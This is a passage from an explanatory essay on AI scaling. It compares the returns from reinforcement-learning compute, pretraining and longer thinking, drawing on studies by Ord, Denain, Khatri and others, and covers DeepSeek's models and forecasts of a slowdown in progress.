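| Pretraining behind one GPT generation | 100× | Ord's figure for the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 |
| Thinking worth one GPT generation | 1,000× | Jones and Epoch AI |
| RL worth one GPT generation | 1,000,000× | The 1,000× above, with twice as many tenfold increases |

The last figure therefore depends on the unnumbered axes, even though it concerns pretraining. It also changes greatly with the ratio between the two slopes. A ratio of 2 gives a million, the unrounded o1 figures give about 285,000, and a ratio of 1.5 gives about 32,000.

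Poor returns from RL mattered little while it used a small share of training compute. In one of Ord's examples, o1's RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining and o3's uses 10%, so a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about 9%. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested in July 2025 that it had used as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by nearly ten. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 that would add relatively little to the total.

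Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), suggests why RL might scale badly. Late in pretraining, each token can teach a model about 3 bits of information. In RL, a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may take 10,000 tokens, or a million on long agent tasks. Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on learning, and that one bit about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web page.

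The slope becomes shallower only if RL gets less efficient as it continues. If every gain from RL took 10,000 times as much compute, the curve would move to the right on a logarithmic chart but keep its slope. RL can become less efficient when attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. Using 100 times as much compute then allows only 10 times as many steps, which would halve the slope. Developers could avoid some of this decline by controlling the length of attempts.

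### Denain's objections

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs. He also agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more thinking, extra thinking often uses compute more efficiently than extra RL. But he doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers, and the slopes of such charts often depend on details that outsiders don't know.

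Denain also argues that the slope has probably improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a small part of the budget, and developers have since found better algorithms and built better and more varied training tasks. In one experiment he cites, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, DeepSeek's method, although at a much smaller scale than o1. If the slope on Ord's chart doubled, scores would rise as steeply with RL compute as they do with longer thinking, and going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more.

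Denain also argues that the charts may not capture all the gains from RL, because much of the work since o3 has gone into applying it to subjects other than mathematics and coding. A developer who spends ten times as much on RL but spreads it over ten subjects may gain little on AIME and a lot elsewhere. He adds that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking. The gain from RL on those tasks can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

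Denain makes a strong case against the precise figure, but his claim that returns are now much better is more speculative, because laboratories haven't published newer curves with numbers on them.

### An S-shaped curve

The experiment Denain cites is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of it on a model with 8 billion parameters, which they first trained to imitate written-out reasoning. They then ran RL on about 52,000 mathematics problems and regularly tested the model on another 1,000 from the same collection. They found that its score follows an S-shaped curve:

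R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the RL compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B at 2 and C_mid at 4,000 GPU-hours. It scores 36% after 2,000 hours, 45% after 4,000 and 54% after 8,000. Two more doublings raise it only to 58.2% and 59.5%. Around the midpoint, where each doubling adds 9 points, the curve looks straight on a logarithmic chart. Ord assumes that OpenAI's lines are the middle of such a curve. You can't tell from the slope there how high the ceiling is.

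Khatri and colleagues tested whether early results could predict later ones. In their longest run, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores stayed close to the prediction. The curve's fitted ceiling was 64.5%. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceilings agreed to within about 2 points.

This is good evidence that RL on a fixed base model has diminishing returns when the set of problems is also fixed. More compute in these runs meant more passes through the same problems, so the curve doesn't show whether the model has reached the limits of its base or has learned all it can from those problems.

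### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% without changing the base model, just by calculating the model's final layer more precisely. RL systems usually generate attempts with one program and update the model with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The more precise calculation reduces this mismatch. Anyone who had trained only with the less precise calculation could have mistaken the 52% ceiling for the limit of the base model.

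Other changes also raised the ceiling:

- a different formula for turning rewards into updates
- more problems in each training step
- a maximum attempt length of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000

The longer limit slowed early progress, so a short experiment would have wrongly favoured a shorter one. This result also fits the evidence that some models stop gaining from extra thinking because their training attempts were too short.

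Some choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how the system scaled the rewards and whether it kept generating new attempts while the model was updating. But a poor choice that lowers the ceiling in one recipe may have little effect on it in another. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most of the resulting versions had similar ceilings, even when they reversed the change in precision.

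*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists training data, checker quality, context length and model architecture among the factors that can change the ceiling, and numerical precision and the update formula among those that more directly affect speed. This grouping agrees with the tests of the combined recipe but not with the earlier tests.

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison shows that a stronger base model helps, but not which difference mattered.

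Researchers can't observe a ceiling directly, and their estimate of it depends on the formula they fit. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%, although the scores were levelling off near 65%. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studies Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. According to the *Primer*, its formula says that the logarithm of the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate that depends on model size. That formula has no plateau, so a good fit over some range can't rule one out. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the S-shaped curve for a theorem-proving system and treats the fitted ceiling as a supplement to long training runs, not a replacement for them.

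Later work also found limits to prediction. Cheng and colleagues, who studied how RL changes a model's choice of strategies, show mathematically that S-shaped and straight-line curves can both approximate the same kind of training. When they predicted later results from early ones, the reliability of their forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how best to use a given amount of RL compute, with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models already trained to follow instructions. As compute grew, it became better to make more attempts at each problem in each step, because making only a few gave fast progress but an early plateau. On hard problems, more attempts helped the model find rare successes. The gains eventually stopped, and in one set of runs 2,048 attempts per problem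 did no better than 512. They argue that such saturation is expected when both the base model and the problem set stay the same.

How far post-training can raise scores seems to depend on the subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best scores that models reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. On some tasks, models soon reached a stable ceiling set by their size, but in mathematics the ceiling kept rising over time. Better post-training may explain that rise, although newer base models also learn from better data.

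### The same RL on stronger bases

None of these experiments changes only the amount of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did that in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess, where models small enough to train many times can still play reasonably well. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, and trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then applied RL to chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if every move was correct. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

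Models that were better at predicting moves in new human games before RL also solved more puzzles after it. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more RL. Base models with more pretraining also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in RL, so RL did not help weaker models catch up.

Extra money is not always best spent on pretraining, however. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Once the base was good enough, extra RL raised the success rate of a single attempt more than extra pretraining did. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better choice, which fits the earlier evidence that RL improves a model's reliability more than it widens the range of problems the model can solve.

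Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They started RL from 14 versions of the model, pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. This tests the effect of a stronger base more directly than any comparison of commercial models. However, the models are tiny, and most of the runs ended before the scores levelled off, so the results show how fast RL improves scores more clearly than where the improvement stops.

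### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's series of models built on V3-Base is the closest public equivalent, for large models, to an experiment that holds the base model fixed. The table gives their scores on AIME 2025 and their ratings on Codeforces, a programming competition site that rates contestants much like chess players.

| Model | Further pretraining since the previous row | AIME 2025 | Codeforces rating |
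|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Starting point (V3-Base) | 70.0% | 1,530 |
| R1-0528 | None reported | 87.5% | 1,930 |
| V3.1, thinking | 839 billion tokens | 88.4% | 2,091 |
| V3.2-Exp | 946 billion tokens | 89.3% | 2,121 |
| V3.2, thinking | None reported | 93.1% | 2,386 |

The step from R1 to R1-0528, released in May 2025, comes closest to isolating post-training. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek kept the original architecture and used more computing power and better algorithms. However, the average chain of thought on AIME also grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-R1-0528* model card on Hugging Face. If R1 had gained 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the rate Ord read from the o1 chart, the extra length would explain about 8.5 points of the 17.5-point gain. The other half would come from better reasoning at the same length, a larger share than Ord found for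 Claude. This split is rough because R1 might have gained less from the extra tokens.

DeepSeek changed the base model for V3.1 by training it on another 839 billion tokens of long documents, according to the model card. That is equal to about 6% of V3's original pretraining. V3.1's thinking version answered faster than R1-0528 with similar quality. It did slightly better on mathematics and programming competitions but slightly worse on GPQA Diamond (80.1% against 81.0%) and Humanity's Last Exam (15.9% against 17.7%).

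The large improvements were in tool use. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, V3.1 solved 66.0% even with thinking switched off, compared with 44.6% for R1-0528. On Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 5.7% to 31.3%. DeepSeek credits post-training for the improvement in tool use. These results support Denain's point about wider training, because AIME scores showed almost no progress between the two models.

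The next change to the base was mainly meant to make the model cheaper to run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's technical report, describes a form of attention in which each token draws on only 2,048 earlier ones. The model needed about 946 billion tokens of further training to adapt to it. To check that the new attention didn't hurt performance, DeepSeek applied the same post-training strategy as for the latest version of V3.1 and released the result as V3.2-Exp. The two models performed similarly; on AIME 2025, for example, V3.2-Exp scored 89.3%, compared with 88.4% for V3.1, according to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*. So the extra pretraining, although substantial, seems to have added little to reasoning.

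V3.2 has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp, and the report describes no further pretraining between them. According to figures in Brewing Intelligence's blog post *DeepSeek-V3.2*, V3.2 gained 3.8 points on AIME and 265 on Codeforces over V3.2-Exp. Post-training on much the same base was still bringing improvements almost a year after R1.

DeepSeek has published only partial figures for the compute this took. R1-Zero's RL used about 4% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining. For V3.2, DeepSeek reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, but that budget covers more than RL. DeepSeek first used RL to train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It then trained one model on their outputs and ran RL on that model across all the subjects. It also created more than 1,800 practice environments for agents and made several changes to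 keep long RL runs stable.

These figures allow a rough test of Ord's rule. The AIME score rose by 23 points from R1 to V3.2. At 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, that gain would take about 35 times as much RL compute. Starting from R1-Zero's 4%, the total would exceed V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek would probably not have described so large a budget as "exceeding 10%", so it probably got better returns than the rule predicts, helped by better algorithms, new training data and possibly the additional pretraining. The rule may still hold when a developer increases only RL compute.

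DeepSeek also made an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, to see how far longer thinking could go. It trained this version only on reasoning and reduced the penalty for long answers. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The same base model could therefore support higher scores than the ordinary V3.2 achieved. But Speciale also learned from a new set of mathematical proofs, so longer thinking may not explain all of the improvement.

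The limit is clearer for factual knowledge. Between R1 and R1-0528, the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 30.1% to 27.8% while mathematics scores rose sharply. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes a passage from the V3.2 report saying that the model still had less world knowledge than leading commercial models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek planned to close that gap with more pretraining.

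## Can longer thinking make up for a smaller base model?

DeepSeek improved its models for almost a year without building a much stronger base. This raises the question of how much pretraining longer thinking could replace. If it could replace pretraining no matter how much was skipped, the base model would not limit performance.

### The exchange rate

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much extra computation per answer makes up for a given cut in training computation (*Trading off compute in training and inference*, Epoch AI).

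A developer can trade training compute for compute per answer only within a limited range of training. Within that range, a model with less training can still reach a given score, such as 70%, by using more compute on each answer. Below that range, the model has too little training to reach 70%, however long it works. Beyond the upper end, more training no longer reduces the compute needed per answer, because even a very well-trained model needs some minimum amount to answer.

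Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the size of that slope for three kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Cut in training compute | Extra compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10× | 10–100× |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

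The last row is the least certain. It comes mainly from programming tests in which any correct attempt counted, and it extends a fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. The slope can also shrink as performance approaches perfect. In the board game Hex, about 40 times more search could replace 10 times more training for weak programs, but perfect play needed a minimum amount of each. Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data to fit a curve for chain of thought, so their figures are better evidence about search and repeated sampling than about longer reasoning.

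The rate that Ord used to compare RL with pretraining comes partly from this work. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord writes that ten times more thinking often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining.

Even when longer thinking can make up for a large cut in training compute, it can raise total compute if the model has many users. Suppose a tenfold cut in training requires 30 times more compute per answer. The cut saves 90% of the training compute, but the longer answers add 29 times the compute that the larger model would have used to serve its users. Total compute falls only if serving the larger model would have taken less than about 3% of its training compute. That may be true of a model built for a few research problems, but serving a popular model over its lifetime often takes far more compute than training it.

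### A model 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model that used extra compute with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the test was 500 MATH problems. The comparison assumed that both models were pretrained on the same amount of data.

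To make the total budgets equal, they counted 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token the model generates. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can multiply its compute per answer by

M + 3 · (M − 1) / R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was pretrained on. With M at 14, the model can use 258 times as much compute on each answer if it is lightly used (R = 0.16), but only 16 times as much if it is heavily used (R = 22).

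Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy and medium questions, extra test-time compute generally beat the larger model, especially when R was low. On the hardest questions it helped very little, and using the compute for pretraining was more effective. They concluded that test-time and pretraining compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

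The set-up favoured the small model in several ways. Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned it to revise its answers and had trained a verifier to score each step of a solution, while the larger model had no such fine-tuning or verifier. They also used the correct answers to sort the questions by difficulty and did not count the compute this took. The larger model had only one attempt, so the experiment doesn't show that the small model could match it if both reasoned for longer.

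*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The small models searched for solutions with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores partial solutions, so some of the ability came from that network. The best search method depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

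### The price of a long chain

These comparisons can also underestimate how much processing time a small model's thinking takes. *Kinetics* (2025) argues that earlier work counted arithmetic but ignored the time a processor spends fetching data from memory, which grows with longer chains and more samples. When that time is included, extra thinking is a more efficient use of processing time on models above a certain size than on smaller ones.

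Attention is the main reason. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* estimates that attention takes about 2% of a typical model's arithmetic at 512 tokens, 12% at 4,000 and more than half at 32,000. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter omits attention, so at 32,000 tokens the true amount of arithmetic is more than twice what the rule gives.

That study found that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by thinking for longer, and used less compute overall, even with attention included. Its results for Alibaba's Qwen3 allow a comparison within one model family.

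| Model | Trained for long reasoning? | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 50.0% | 33.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 76.7% | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | 53.3% | 43.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 83.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The small reasoning model beats the larger ordinary one on both mathematics competitions and ties with it on science. But the larger model improves by a similar amount with reasoning training, so it is still ahead when both models have that training. These differences are imprecise because each model answered each question only once, and a single AIME or HMMT problem is worth 3.3 points.

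The 30-billion-parameter model is larger in the number of parameters it stores, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so a token takes no more arithmetic than on the 4-billion-parameter model. It may not have needed more training compute either.

### How much thinking replaces a tenfold cut in training?

Some proposals for regulating AI would limit how much compute developers can use for training. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) asked whether longer thinking would let developers get around such limits. The analysis combines benchmark results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It groups models by the number of tokens they used and averages the ten best scores in each group.

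Scores levelled off as token use grew in models from every half-year release period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and usually reached their best scores at larger budgets, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. Groups of models trained with more compute scored higher at any token budget.

The plateau is weaker evidence than it looks because each point on these curves averages different models. A flat curve shows that the models that write the most don't score the highest, but a single model might still improve if it wrote more. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, where the early estimates found the most room for substitution.

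Ruiloba Portilla uses GPQA Diamond results to calculate how many more tokens make up for less training compute. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude more. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The corrected figure still falls within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two.

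The factor of 14.4 is also a ratio of tokens, and a token takes less computation on a smaller model. Suppose the developer made the tenfold cut in training compute by reducing parameters and data by a factor of about 3.2 each. Each token would then take about 3.2 times less computation, so 14.4 times as many tokens would need only 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. If the whole cut came from the data, the model would be the same size and would need the full 14.4 times as much compute. So thinking may be a better substitute than the post suggests, at least at this score on this test.

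Another possible explanation is that the comparison is largely between reasoning models and ordinary ones. If each run covered the test's 198 questions once, the models with more training used about 560 tokens per question, the length of a short worked answer, while those with less training used about 8,100, the length of a full chain of thought. The models also differ in age and developer, and the estimates of training compute are rough for most closed models.

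### gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, removes some of those differences. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, and both have low, medium and high effort settings. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget.

Which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one for each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks, perhaps because the smaller one had already solved much of what it could, or because the larger one had less room to improve on the easy tests.

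These results suggest that thinking replaces training better on easier tasks, although the post concludes at one point that it does so best on harder ones. If the larger model gains more from each tenfold increase in tokens, the smaller model falls further behind as both think for longer. The exact ratios are unreliable, since each slope comes from only two points, the low and high settings.

Longer thinking can make up for a smaller base model more in some subjects than in others. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 43%, 57% and 80% on AIME 2025 at low, medium and high effort. On GPQA Diamond it scored 55%, 69% and 71%. Going from medium to high effort therefore added 23 points in mathematics but only 2 in science.

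Size explains only part of the gap between the two models. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one has 21 billion, but the larger one uses only 1.4 times as many for each token (5.1 billion compared with 3.6 billion). If training compute is proportional to the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens, a ninefold difference in compute means that the larger model was also trained on about six times as many tokens.

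### The "reasoning floor"

A smaller model may do worse than a larger one because of its base or because of its later training. Comparing two models of the same size separates these explanations. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, given up to 256 attempts per question, with a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. The paper is listed in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Think Deep, Think Fast*.

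The ordinary model never caught up with the reasoning model on difficult mathematics and science questions, even when Wang and colleagues used majority voting, asked it to revise its answers, or had it grade its own attempts. They call the level at which the ordinary model stopped improving the "reasoning floor". When they cut the reasoning model's thinking short, its accuracy fell towards the same level. Ordinary models were competitive only when the budget was very small.

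This result shows that sampling an ordinary model many times can't replace reasoning training. The two models are the same size, so it doesn't show what a smaller base could achieve. The experiment also used no separately trained verifier, which might have raised the ordinary model's limit.

Wang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the reasoning model's advantage, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama version learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Some of the apparent benefit of longer thinking in the smaller model therefore depended on a much larger base model.

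### What reasoning training is worth in pretraining

Epoch AI tried in 2025 to express the benefit of reasoning training as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining to get the same improvement without it. The method has three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score from pretraining compute, using one family of models.
2. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
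3. Divide that by the compute used to train the ordinary model.

On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1. For Claude, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much across three benchmarks, with a central value of about 10. If one GPT generation is a hundredfold increase in pretraining, as Ord assumes, a tenfold increase is half a generation. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

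That 20% doesn't account for the whole factor of ten, because the reasoning models also generated more tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on as with it off. A tenfold increase in pretraining on more data would not have changed the length of the answers.

The gain also depends on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on practice AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, where a model guesses where someone took a photo, or on a test of creative writing. Subject matter alone doesn't predict the result, though. On AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open questions, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning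 model that probably had more training compute.

These estimates depend on which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, which is uncertain. They may also be too low. The older models on the fitted curve improved partly through better methods, so the curve may overstate how much extra compute alone raises scores. If it does, matching a reasoning model's score with an ordinary model would take more compute than the curve implies.

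### Longer problems

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the chance of success fell exponentially as problems got longer in five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. When success declines this way, a small model given many attempts can match a large one on short problems but has almost no chance of solving long ones.

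They used four tasks that they could make as long as they liked, such as adding n numbers or checking whether n brackets match. For each length, up to 500, the models attempted 100 problems. The success rate approximately followed

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate on the shortest problems, p∞ is the rate approached on very long ones, and ν sets how quickly the success rate falls as problems get longer. On addition, ν rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, growing roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69. Doubling a model's size therefore let it handle problems about 1.6 times as long.

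We can use these values to calculate when extra attempts can make up for a smaller model. We assume that p₀ is 1 and p∞ is 0, that attempts are independent and equally long on both models, and that a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. The table shows how many attempts the smallest model would need to match one attempt by the largest.

| Numbers to add | 1.5B success rate | 70B success rate | Attempts the 1.5B model needs | Compute relative to one 70B attempt |
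|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.3× |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 | 1.3× |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 1,700 | 36× |
| 300 | 0.001% | 44% | 50,000 | 1,100× |

The small model needs less compute than the larger one for 50 numbers, but it isn't a workable choice for 300. As the problems get longer, it reaches the vertical part of the L-shaped curve. Without a checker, it would reach that part on shorter problems.

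One long chain might do better than many separate attempts, because a model could check each partial sum before moving on. Laber and colleagues did not test this, because they let each model choose how long to think, up to 75,000 tokens. They found that a larger base raised the success rate but did not shorten the thinking, since correct answers from larger models were about as long as those from smaller ones.

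The four smaller models come from the Qwen family and the largest from Llama, and the two families differ in pretraining and tokenization. Laber and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may distort the measured effect of model size. A short program also solves all four tasks perfectly, so a model that can run code would avoid the decline.

### Small models with more training

A small base model can still be pretrained on a lot of text. The standard pretraining recipe, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. But this recipe leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer can "overtrain" a smaller model on far more text than the recipe suggests, so that each answer takes less compute.

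Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out the best choice when the model will make several attempts at each problem. Their Train-to-Test scaling laws choose the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k that give the best pass@k within two budgets:

6 · N · D ≤ training budget

2 · N · k ≤ inference budget

Small models do well because, by the second line, halving N allows twice as many attempts. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. At every training budget, the best model was much smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal size and was trained on much more text.

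They also overtrained models to check the prediction. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best conventionally trained model, which had 455 million parameters. Both had the same training and inference budgets. By the formulas above, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and made 27 attempts, while the larger was trained on about 21 and made 2. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although the best amount of overtraining decreased.

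In this experiment, extra attempts made up for having fewer parameters, but they did not replace pretraining compute, which was equal for both models. A regulator's limit on training compute would therefore not restrict this method, but a developer with a weak base model couldn't use it to make up for less pretraining. The result also depends on counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, and it comes from tiny models giving very short answers. On one of the eight tests, the better model scored 0.14% and the other scored 0.07%.

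Commercial developers have moved in the same direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking relative to the Chinchilla size by about 42% a year. There may be a limit to this. The same analysis cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a certain size can't learn rare, complex tasks, however much text they see.

### Where the trade works

On mathematics, programming and similar tasks, longer thinking can probably make up for about a tenfold difference in pretraining, and sometimes more. The smaller model must already solve the problem occasionally, and it helps a great deal if something can check the answer. Beyond that range, the number of attempts or tokens needed grows too fast to be practical. Longer thinking is a poor substitute for missing facts, which Villalobos and Atkinson excluded from their estimate for ordinary language tasks. Consistent with this,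 DeepSeek's factual score fell after more reasoning training.

The factor of ten is uncertain because the models differ in more than size, and several of these differences favour the small model. In Snell and colleagues' experiment, only the small model had special training and a verifier. In the comparison between models with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the small model had a second network to guide it. Many small reasoning models also learned from the outputs of much larger ones. For example, a developer who trains a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning avoids paying for a large base model only because DeepSeek already trained one.

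## Have the forecasts of a slowdown come true?

If longer thinking can replace only a limited amount of pretraining, and more RL on the same base brings diminishing returns, progress should slow once laboratories have used up the easy gains from both. In 2025, several researchers forecast such a slowdown. The best models have since improved about as fast as before, but some of them are built on new base models, so their progress is weak evidence about what a fixed base could have achieved.

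### Reaching the limit of total compute

In May 2025, Josh You forecast for Epoch AI that growth in RL compute might slow within a year. OpenAI had said that it trained o3, released four months after o1, with ten times as much compute, almost certainly meaning RL compute. RL compute could grow that fast only because it was still small. Once it reached the scale of the largest training runs, it could grow no faster than they did, which was about fourfold a year.

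The predicted date of the slowdown depends on how far RL compute was from that of the largest training runs, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI put DeepSeek-R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Josh You used R1 as a rough guide to o1. With ten times as much, o3 would be at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the largest runs. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about six months, even with the largest runs still growing. A thousandfold gap would take about 15 months. The R1 estimate was probably too high, since it put RL at 20% of pretraining compute, whereas DeepSeek's later figures for R1-Zero imply about 4% of pretraining GPU-hours. But a fivefold overestimate would delay the predicted date by less than four months.

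After that point, a tenfold increase in RL compute would take about 20 months instead of four. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, RL compute would then raise scores a fifth as fast. You's wording was more cautious for capabilities than for compute: progress "may slow down". A shortage of suitable practice problems could stall RL sooner, while better data and algorithms could keep scores rising after compute growth slows.

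### One more cheap step

Ord reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, based on the poor returns to RL. He expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling" after perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5. He estimated that gaining the equivalent of a GPT generation through RL alone would require replacing every GPU in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size.

This forecast depended on Ord's belief that the growth of pretraining had already stalled, leaving longer thinking as the only kind of compute that companies could keep increasing. His preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, predicts that most further gains from RL-trained models will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, early in 2026, he still thought the gains from RL were unsustainable, but he now suspected that companies would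 return to pretraining for whatever it could still add, and would end up increasing pretraining, RL and thinking length together.

### Time horizons and compute growth

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. On software tasks, the horizon for a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explain this trend by the growth of compute. Their model starts from

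Y = F(A · C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling the efficiency helps as much as doubling the compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Since time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates, F has to be a power law with some exponent γ, which gives

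growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

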